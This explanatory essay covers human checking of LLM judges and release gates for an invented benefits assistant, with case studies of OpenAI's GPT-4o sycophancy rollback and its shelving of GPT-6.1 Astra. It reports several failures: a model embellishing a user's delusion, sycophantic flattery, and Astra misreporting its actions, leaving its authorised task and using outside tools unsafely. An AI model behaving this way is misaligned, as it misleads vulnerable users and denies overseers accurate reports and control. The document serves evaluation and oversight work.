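The panel's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across the criteria. It was highest on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, which is easy to see in the text. It was lowest on whether the reply encouraged or embellished the delusion, as one reply that the researchers single out did. The user believed that hostile forces were hunting them, and the model accepted this and suggested building a barrier against those forces.

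The figures for single criteria are rough because they come from only 64 replies. The two raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so it is unclear how well they or the judges would match specialists. Still, a developer who reported only the overall 0.74 would hide a large gap between criteria. Kim cites an even wider gap from research on empathic communication, where kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a reply.

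#### How much a weak judge adds to the work

A team can send more human checks to the questions on which the judge is weak, and Kim calculated how many checks this saves. In the main example, a judge has assessed 1,000 items, and the team wants an estimate as precise as 200 human labels would give. The judge predicts people's ratings well for half of the items (an R² of 0.8) and poorly for the other half (0.3). The plan with the fewest checks has people check 33 of the predictable items and 61 of the others, 94 in all. By the same formula, checking both halves at the same rate would take about 101.

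The saving was at most 12.9% when the gap between the two groups was larger (0.8 and 0.1), and barely 2% when it was moderate (0.6 and 0.3).

A weak judge does not add much to the number of human labels needed either. To estimate the benefits candidate's win rate within 6 points, the advisers need about 200 labels with the present judge and 270 without one. The judge's weakness would therefore justify checking only about a third more pairs, so the case for checking several times as many in a system that affects people rests mainly on the stakes.

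However, these averages understate how much an unreliable judge matters when a single type of fault is dangerous. Replies that embellish a user's delusions, for example, might be a tiny share of all errors and barely affect the win rate. People have to look for these replies if the judge can't recognise them.

### When serious failures are rare

Adding more random checks is a poor way to find a rare fault. If one benefits answer in 1,000 would lead a claimant to give up a payment they depend on, checking 200 random answers would give an 18% chance of seeing at least one. Even if advisers read the candidate's answers to all 2,300 prompts, there would be a 10% chance that none contained the fault.

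The alternative is to collect prompts on which the failure is likely. Reese and colleagues did this by using only messages from people with symptoms of psychosis. Huang and colleagues started with 1.4 million English messages from real ChatGPT conversations, used a small, cheap model to discard most of them, then passed the rest through two stronger models. That left 1,047 candidates, and 322 after they removed duplicates and near-duplicates. A benefits team could search its own logs in the same way for questions about sanctions, evictions or missed deadlines, though the small model may discard failures it can't detect.

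Some failures appear only in longer conversations. Huang and colleagues also collected 229 conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one broke a rule. The models they tested failed more often on these than on opening messages. If the benefits suite contains only single questions, it can't show whether the assistant starts to agree with a claimant's mistaken belief after the claimant repeats it several times.

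People should then check every answer in this critical set, because a sample could again miss dangerous ones. If they read 300 such answers and find none that are dangerous, they can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers on prompts of that kind is below about 1%. That limit doesn't apply to the assistant's answers in general.

### When the harm falls on a small group

The overall win rate can look acceptable even when one group gets a worse service. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 invented pairs concern people who receive carers' benefits. If people preferred the candidate in 50% of the other pairs but in only 20% of these, the overall win rate would be 48.5%. That drop of 1.5 points would be easy to dismiss as chance, even though the service for carers had become much worse.

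Checking the same percentage of every group leaves too few checks in small groups. If advisers checked 10% of the carers' 100 pairs, the margin of error on that group's win rate would be about 31 points either way. Checking all 100 would reduce it to about 10 points. For a margin of 5 points, the team would need about 385 pairs, so it would have to write more prompts about carers.

The work grows with the number of groups. Checking 100 cases in each of ten groups would take 1,000 checks, half of the whole comparison. Developers can't check every possible group this thoroughly, so they should choose those where a worse answer would do the most damage or where people are least able to get help elsewhere.

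Teams also have to know who belongs to each group. A question about carers' benefits reveals that the writer is a carer, but a question about housing support doesn't show whether the writer is disabled or from an ethnic minority. EU law restricts the use of such personal data. Under the 2026 amendment, makers of AI systems that are not high-risk may also use it to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. Teams can avoid the problem by writing test prompts that state the claimant's circumstances, although these prompts may not resemble real claimants' questions.

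### Objections to more checking

The most practical objection to more human checking is delay, because if the candidate is better, users get worse answers during the checking. In the earlier invented example, Candidate A got 40 more answers right per 1,000 than the incumbent. If claimants asked 1,000 such questions a day, each day's delay would mean 40 more wrong answers. Three advisers working five hours a day could check 600 pairs in two days, and claimants would get about 80 more wrong answers in that time.

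That delay may be worthwhile if it avoids a release that does lasting harm, but it is harder to justify if the incumbent is already giving dangerous advice. An urgent repair to one rule needs a quick check of the questions it affects, and the full comparison can wait for the next ordinary release. Waiting is also less useful if the extra checks could not change the decision, so the developers should decide beforehand what result would make them hold back the candidate.

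Another objection is that an even spread wastes effort on pairs where little is at stake. Suppose the benefits team can afford 600 checks. It could spend them all on a random sample, which would rule out a win rate below 45% if the estimate stayed at 48%. Or it could divide them:

| Checks | Where they go | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Random pairs | A win rate below about 43% is unlikely |
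| 100 | Every pair about carers' benefits | That group's win rate, within about 10 points |
| 300 | Prompts likely to cause serious failures | If none fails, a failure rate below about 1% on such prompts |

The divided plan is probably better for this kind of assistant. It limits the average less tightly, but it provides evidence on two kinds of harm that the average can hide. The random part is still necessary because the team chose the other 400 by guessing where the trouble would be. The extra checks on carers also need to be weighted if they are included in the overall win rate.

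More checks also don't correct reviewers' own biases. Kim's method treats human ratings as correct, but Kim concedes that in many clinical settings this is "a pragmatic choice rather than a settled fact". A team with a fixed budget may learn more by having a second adviser judge the same 100 pairs than by collecting single verdicts on another 100.

### Who should check

The right reviewer depends on which mistake the team is worried about. An adviser who knows benefit law can spot a wrong deadline that a claimant would usually miss. But a claimant can tell when an accurate answer still doesn't make clear which form to fill in. The crowdworkers who rated news summaries in Narayanan's study agreed with one another but couldn't tell good systems from bad ones, so adding more of them would not have helped.

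Experts are scarce, so it makes sense to save them for work that others can't do. In the psychosis study, clinicians helped to write the questions and people without clinical training applied them. That seems reasonable for judging whether a reply recommends professional help. Judging whether a reply embellishes a delusion is harder, and Reese and colleagues plan to use clinically trained raters in future. A benefits team could divide the work in a similar way. Trained staff could check amounts and dates against the official rule, and specialist advisers could take the cases that depend on someone's circumstances.

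Experts disagree as well. One judge in the healthcare review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A team that asks a single specialist won't know whether others would agree. On the critical prompts, where one missed fault can do serious harm, two people should read each answer separately. If each notices a dangerous answer 80% of the time, at least one of them will notice it 96% of the time, provided that one reader's misses are independent of the other's.

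Affected people can contribute before anyone judges a pair. Carers can say which questions they ask, how wrong answers have harmed them, and which losses they would find unacceptable. The team can use their answers to choose the critical prompts and set the margin. The US memorandum likewise directs agencies to seek public feedback on high-impact systems. The team should recruit people from the groups most at risk, pay them, and report their verdicts separately from the experts', because averaging the two would hide any disagreement.

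A team should limit what it asks of the people its system affects. Someone in the middle of an eviction or a mental health crisis should not have to read dozens of bad answers about it. Reese and colleagues used published case descriptions, so they did not have to handle patients' private messages. A team can also work with former claimants, carers' organisations or people who have recovered.

Reviewers need some independence too. Advisers who helped write the candidate's prompts may defend its answers, and staff facing a launch deadline may not want to find faults. For biometric matches, the EU's rule requires people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". A release team could apply the same standard to its reviewers, who need enough authority to report a dangerous answer and have it dealt with before launch.

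## Deciding on release when the judge and people disagree

The benefits developers' judge preferred the candidate in 56% of the pairs where it picked a winner, but the win rate corrected with the advisers' labels is 48%. If the developers decide which figure counts after seeing both, they will be tempted to pick the one that lets them release, so they need to write the release gate before they run the comparison.

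Companies that build the most capable models have policies on dangerous capabilities, which commonly include conditions for halting development and a timetable for evaluations, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended setting risk thresholds in advance and being prepared to pause. A product team can do the same for quality by deciding before the test how large a drop would pause the release.

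### A gate with three outcomes

The gate for the invented assistant starts with *blocking conditions*, which cover failures too serious for any improvement elsewhere to offset. One might apply to the 300 prompts likely to cause serious failures. If people confirm that even one of the candidate's answers would lead a claimant to lose a payment, the developers don't release it.

A condition this strict can keep a worse incumbent in use. Suppose the candidate gives a dangerous answer to 0.5% of such prompts and the incumbent to 2%. The candidate has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 prompts, and if it does, claimants keep a version that gives dangerous answers four times as often. The developers should therefore run the incumbent on the same prompts. If the incumbent does worse, they need to repair the candidate quickly, because claimants are at greater risk until the incumbent is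 replaced.

The second part is a non-inferiority test on the corrected win rate. In the example, the developers accept nothing below 45%, and they calculate a lower and an upper bound, each at one-sided 95% confidence. The outcomes are:

- Release, if no blocking condition applies and the lower bound is above 45%.
- Hold, if a blocking condition applies or the upper bound is below 45%.
- Investigate, in every other case.

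Without the third outcome, the developers would have to treat thin evidence as either a pass or a failure. The table shows roughly how often each outcome would occur with the benefits judge and 200 human labels, if no blocking condition applied.

| Share of pairs in which people would really prefer the candidate | Release | Investigate | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
| 48% | 25% | 74% | under 1% |
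| 45% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 40% | under 1% | 50% | 50% |

A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent has only an even chance of passing. With 600 labels, its chance would be about 86%.

A small sample often leads to "investigate", so the rule also needs a time limit, a list of permitted next steps, and a default, which should normally be to keep the incumbent. Otherwise the developers could keep adding labels until the candidate passed. For example, if the candidate's true win rate is exactly 45%, checking the result at 200 labels and again at 600 raises the chance of releasing it from 5% to about 8%.

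Someone also has to apply the rule. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Even if a benefits team has only a few people, the person who signs the release should not be the one responsible for meeting the launch date.

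### The verdict on the benefits candidate

By the judge's uncorrected verdicts, the candidate's win rate is 56%, with a lower bound of about 54%, so it passes easily. The corrected win rate is 48%, with bounds of about 43% and 53%. The lower bound is below the floor, so the developers have not shown that the candidate is no worse than they can accept. Given the upper bound, they have not shown that it is worse either. If no blocking condition applies, the outcome is "investigate", and they have four choices.

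The developers could collect more labels. If they had planned on 600 labels from the start, that would have been just enough for the candidate to pass with an estimate of 48%. But a rule that allows two looks at the data has to be stricter at each one. The simplest version allows a 2.5% chance of a wrong release at each look, so the candidate would need about 900 labels to pass with the same estimate. Advisers would need 35 hours to label the extra 700. Even then, if people really prefer the candidate 48% of the time, it would pass at the second look only about half the time.

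Fixing the judge's rubric might narrow the interval but would not change what the advisers prefer. Even if the judge reached 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, with 200 labels and an estimate of 48%, the lower bound would be just under 45%. A better rubric is still worth having for the next release.

Releasing the candidate to a small share of benefits claimants is harder to justify than a limited rollout of a film-recommendation chatbot, because a missed appeal might not come to light for months. The developers could instead release it first to advisers, who can catch a wrong deadline before it reaches a claimant. They could also have the candidate answer live questions without showing anyone the answers, to collect new pairs of answers for a later comparison.

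The last choice, keeping the incumbent, is the best one in this case. Showing that a candidate is no worse matters most when it has some other advantage, such as a lower running cost. Here the only evidence of an advantage was the judge's 56%, which the advisers' labels did not support. Showing that the candidate is only slightly worse would not justify 35 hours of the advisers' time. The developers should keep the incumbent, find out why the judge and the advisers disagreed, and improve the candidate. If a supplier were about to withdraw the incumbent, the extra labels and a trial with advisers would be worthwhile.

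### Sorting the disagreements

The judge and the advisers disagreed on 48 of the 200 pairs. Either side could be wrong about any pair, so a second adviser reviews all 48 without seeing the first adviser's choice, the judge's verdict or which version wrote each answer. The developers mix in 48 pairs on which the judge and the first adviser agreed, so that the second adviser can't tell which pairs are in dispute.

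Someone then reads the reasons on both sides and sorts the disagreements by cause.

| Cause | Example | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | The judge chose a fuller answer with the wrong deadline | Change the judge's instructions and test them on other pairs |
| Reviewer error | The adviser relied on last year's payment rate | Correct the label and look for the same mistake in other pairs |
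| Unclear rubric | The rubric doesn't cover benefits the claimant didn't ask about | Settle the point, rewrite the rubric and label the affected pairs again |
| Difference of taste | Both answers have the same facts, but one is brief and the other is warmer | Keep the labels as they are |

The person sorting the disagreements should not know which version each verdict favours, because a team that wants to release could otherwise dismiss every verdict against the candidate as a matter of taste. A disagreement doesn't count as a matter of taste if one of the answers could cost the claimant money.

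Judge errors don't require recalculating the win rate, because the correction already allows for them. Reviewer errors are harder to handle. Suppose the second round shows that the first advisers were wrong on 6 of the 48 pairs, having preferred the incumbent in 4 and the candidate in 2. Correcting those labels would raise the candidate's share of the sample from 48% to 49%, and agreement with the judge from 76% to 79%.

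But the advisers probably also made mistakes on some of the 152 pairs where they agreed with the judge. If the developers correct only the disputed pairs, every change brings the labels closer to the judge's verdicts, whether or not the judge is accurate overall. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this error *discrepant analysis*. Checking the 48 agreed pairs helps to avoid it if the developers chose them at random. If the second adviser finds 3 mistakes among them, there are probably about 10 among all 152. With that many mistakes, having advisers relabel the whole sample is safer than correcting individual labels.

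The developers should add confirmed failures from both versions to the evaluation suite for the next release, so that the new prompts don't all come from one model's weak points.

Adding only the exact question that went wrong to the tests is not enough, because the developers may fix that answer without fixing the cause. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warns about this and wants evidence that an improvement holds beyond the tests where the problem appeared. If the benefits candidate gave the wrong deadline for a housing appeal, the team could write several similar questions and withhold some from the developers.

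### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a disagreement between its metrics and its testers before it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and it sided with the metrics.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial in separate tests. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The finished version of an update therefore has to be tested even when each part did well separately.

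The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and hallucination (invented facts) were used more to track progress, and no release test checked for sycophancy.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because some expert testers were uneasy about its tone and style or felt it was slightly off. It released the update because the A/B test results were good.

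OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. In that statement, the company blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

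#### A larger sample or a better question

A larger random sample would probably not have changed the decision. The A/B test already covered real users, and they liked the model. People often enjoy being agreed with, so collecting more of their preferences would have measured the same enjoyment more precisely.

Asking reviewers a more specific question would probably have helped more. In an invented example, an update flatters users harmfully in one conversation out of 50. Reviewers asked only which answer is better mention the flattery one time in ten, while those asked whether the answer agrees with the user more than the facts justify notice it eight times in ten.

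| Question to reviewers | Conversations checked | Chance of at least one report | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better? | 200 | 33% | 0.4 |
| Which answer is better? | 2,000 | 98% | 4 |
| Does the answer agree too readily? | 200 | 96% | 3 |

In this example, asking the better question helps about as much as making the sample ten times larger. The larger sample also yields only four comments in 2,000 checks, which a manager could easily dismiss as noise.

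OpenAI had reason to ask its hands-on testers about sycophancy in GPT-4o. It had been discussing the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, the published account of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. But it had not told the testers to look for it.

A basic test would also have taken little work. Testers can ask a model each question twice, with the user leaning towards opposite answers, and count how often the model changes its answer to agree. Comparing the counts for the old and new versions shows whether the update made the problem worse. For the benefits assistant, a claimant might insist that it is too late to appeal when there are still two weeks left. The assistant should correct them however sure they sound.

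Nobody can write a question for every possible fault, so some testers still need to explore freely, and the team needs a way to act on what they notice.

#### Whether a doubt should block a release

OpenAI described the choice as whether to launch the update or withhold it because of a few subjective impressions. If investigating had been a third option, the company could have asked the uneasy testers for examples, looked for a pattern and tested both versions for it. The existing model was still working, so a few days' delay would have done little harm.

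OpenAI later promised to let such doubts block a launch. The promise covers behaviour problems, including deception and personality, and the company said it would accept "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" as evidence. It also plans to let some users try certain models before launch if they volunteer to give feedback.

The objection to this policy is that it makes decisions arbitrary. Developers can't refute a feeling that a model is slightly off, and some testers will dislike any change of tone. A manager who wants to delay a release for other reasons can usually find someone with doubts. If each of ten testers independently has a 10% chance of finding a harmless update "off", at least one of them will object to about 65% of harmless updates. Such decisions are also hard to learn from, because an update that never reaches users gives little evidence of whether the doubt was right.

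These are good reasons not to let one vague doubt hold up a release indefinitely, but weaker reasons against a short investigation. The benefits team could give a doubtful adviser two days to supply examples, then have others try to reproduce the problem on both versions. If they confirm a dangerous answer, the blocking condition applies. If they find nothing, the release goes ahead unless the statistical test fails. A named person records the decision and the reasons. For updates that go ahead, the team can later check whose doubts were justified.

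### GPT-6.1 Astra and staged reviews

OpenAI had specific evidence of problems when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor at reporting its actions and keeping to its authorised task, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was not reliable enough to release safely. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

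This decision was easier than the one over GPT-4o, because OpenAI had tests for the faults and a predecessor to compare the model with. In April 2025 the company had used its deception results mainly to track progress. This time a worse result helped to stop a launch, and better performance on tasks did not make up for it.

Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI applied a limit it had set beforehand or decided after seeing the results. Barez welcomed the decision, but wanted independent oversight of such choices and a way to find out how the company makes them. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, told Science Media Centre that a carmaker would not release a car whose brakes sometimes failed. He added that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

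In November, OpenAI described its wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model passes through three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by staff, and release to the public. The Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before a model moves to the next stage, a review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

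Before OpenAI's staff use a new model, some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. Others replay records of earlier internal coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Staff then use the model for real work under constant monitoring. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests and reviews the alerts from staff use, and outside organisations test the most capable models. 日本時事新聞 also reports that the company's internal safety advisory group can examine the decision at any stage.

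Using a model for a while gives staff time to notice faults that nobody thought to test for, though they may not use it as the public does. Many people now ask ChatGPT for very personal advice, which OpenAI says was not a main focus before the GPT-4o episode. Employees who use a model for coding might never see how it answers someone in distress. Similarly, benefits advisers who try out a candidate will phrase their questions better than most claimants, so the team should also give them questions in claimants' own words.

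Two days before it published the account of its stages, OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This partly provides the oversight Barez asked for, although he also argued that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.
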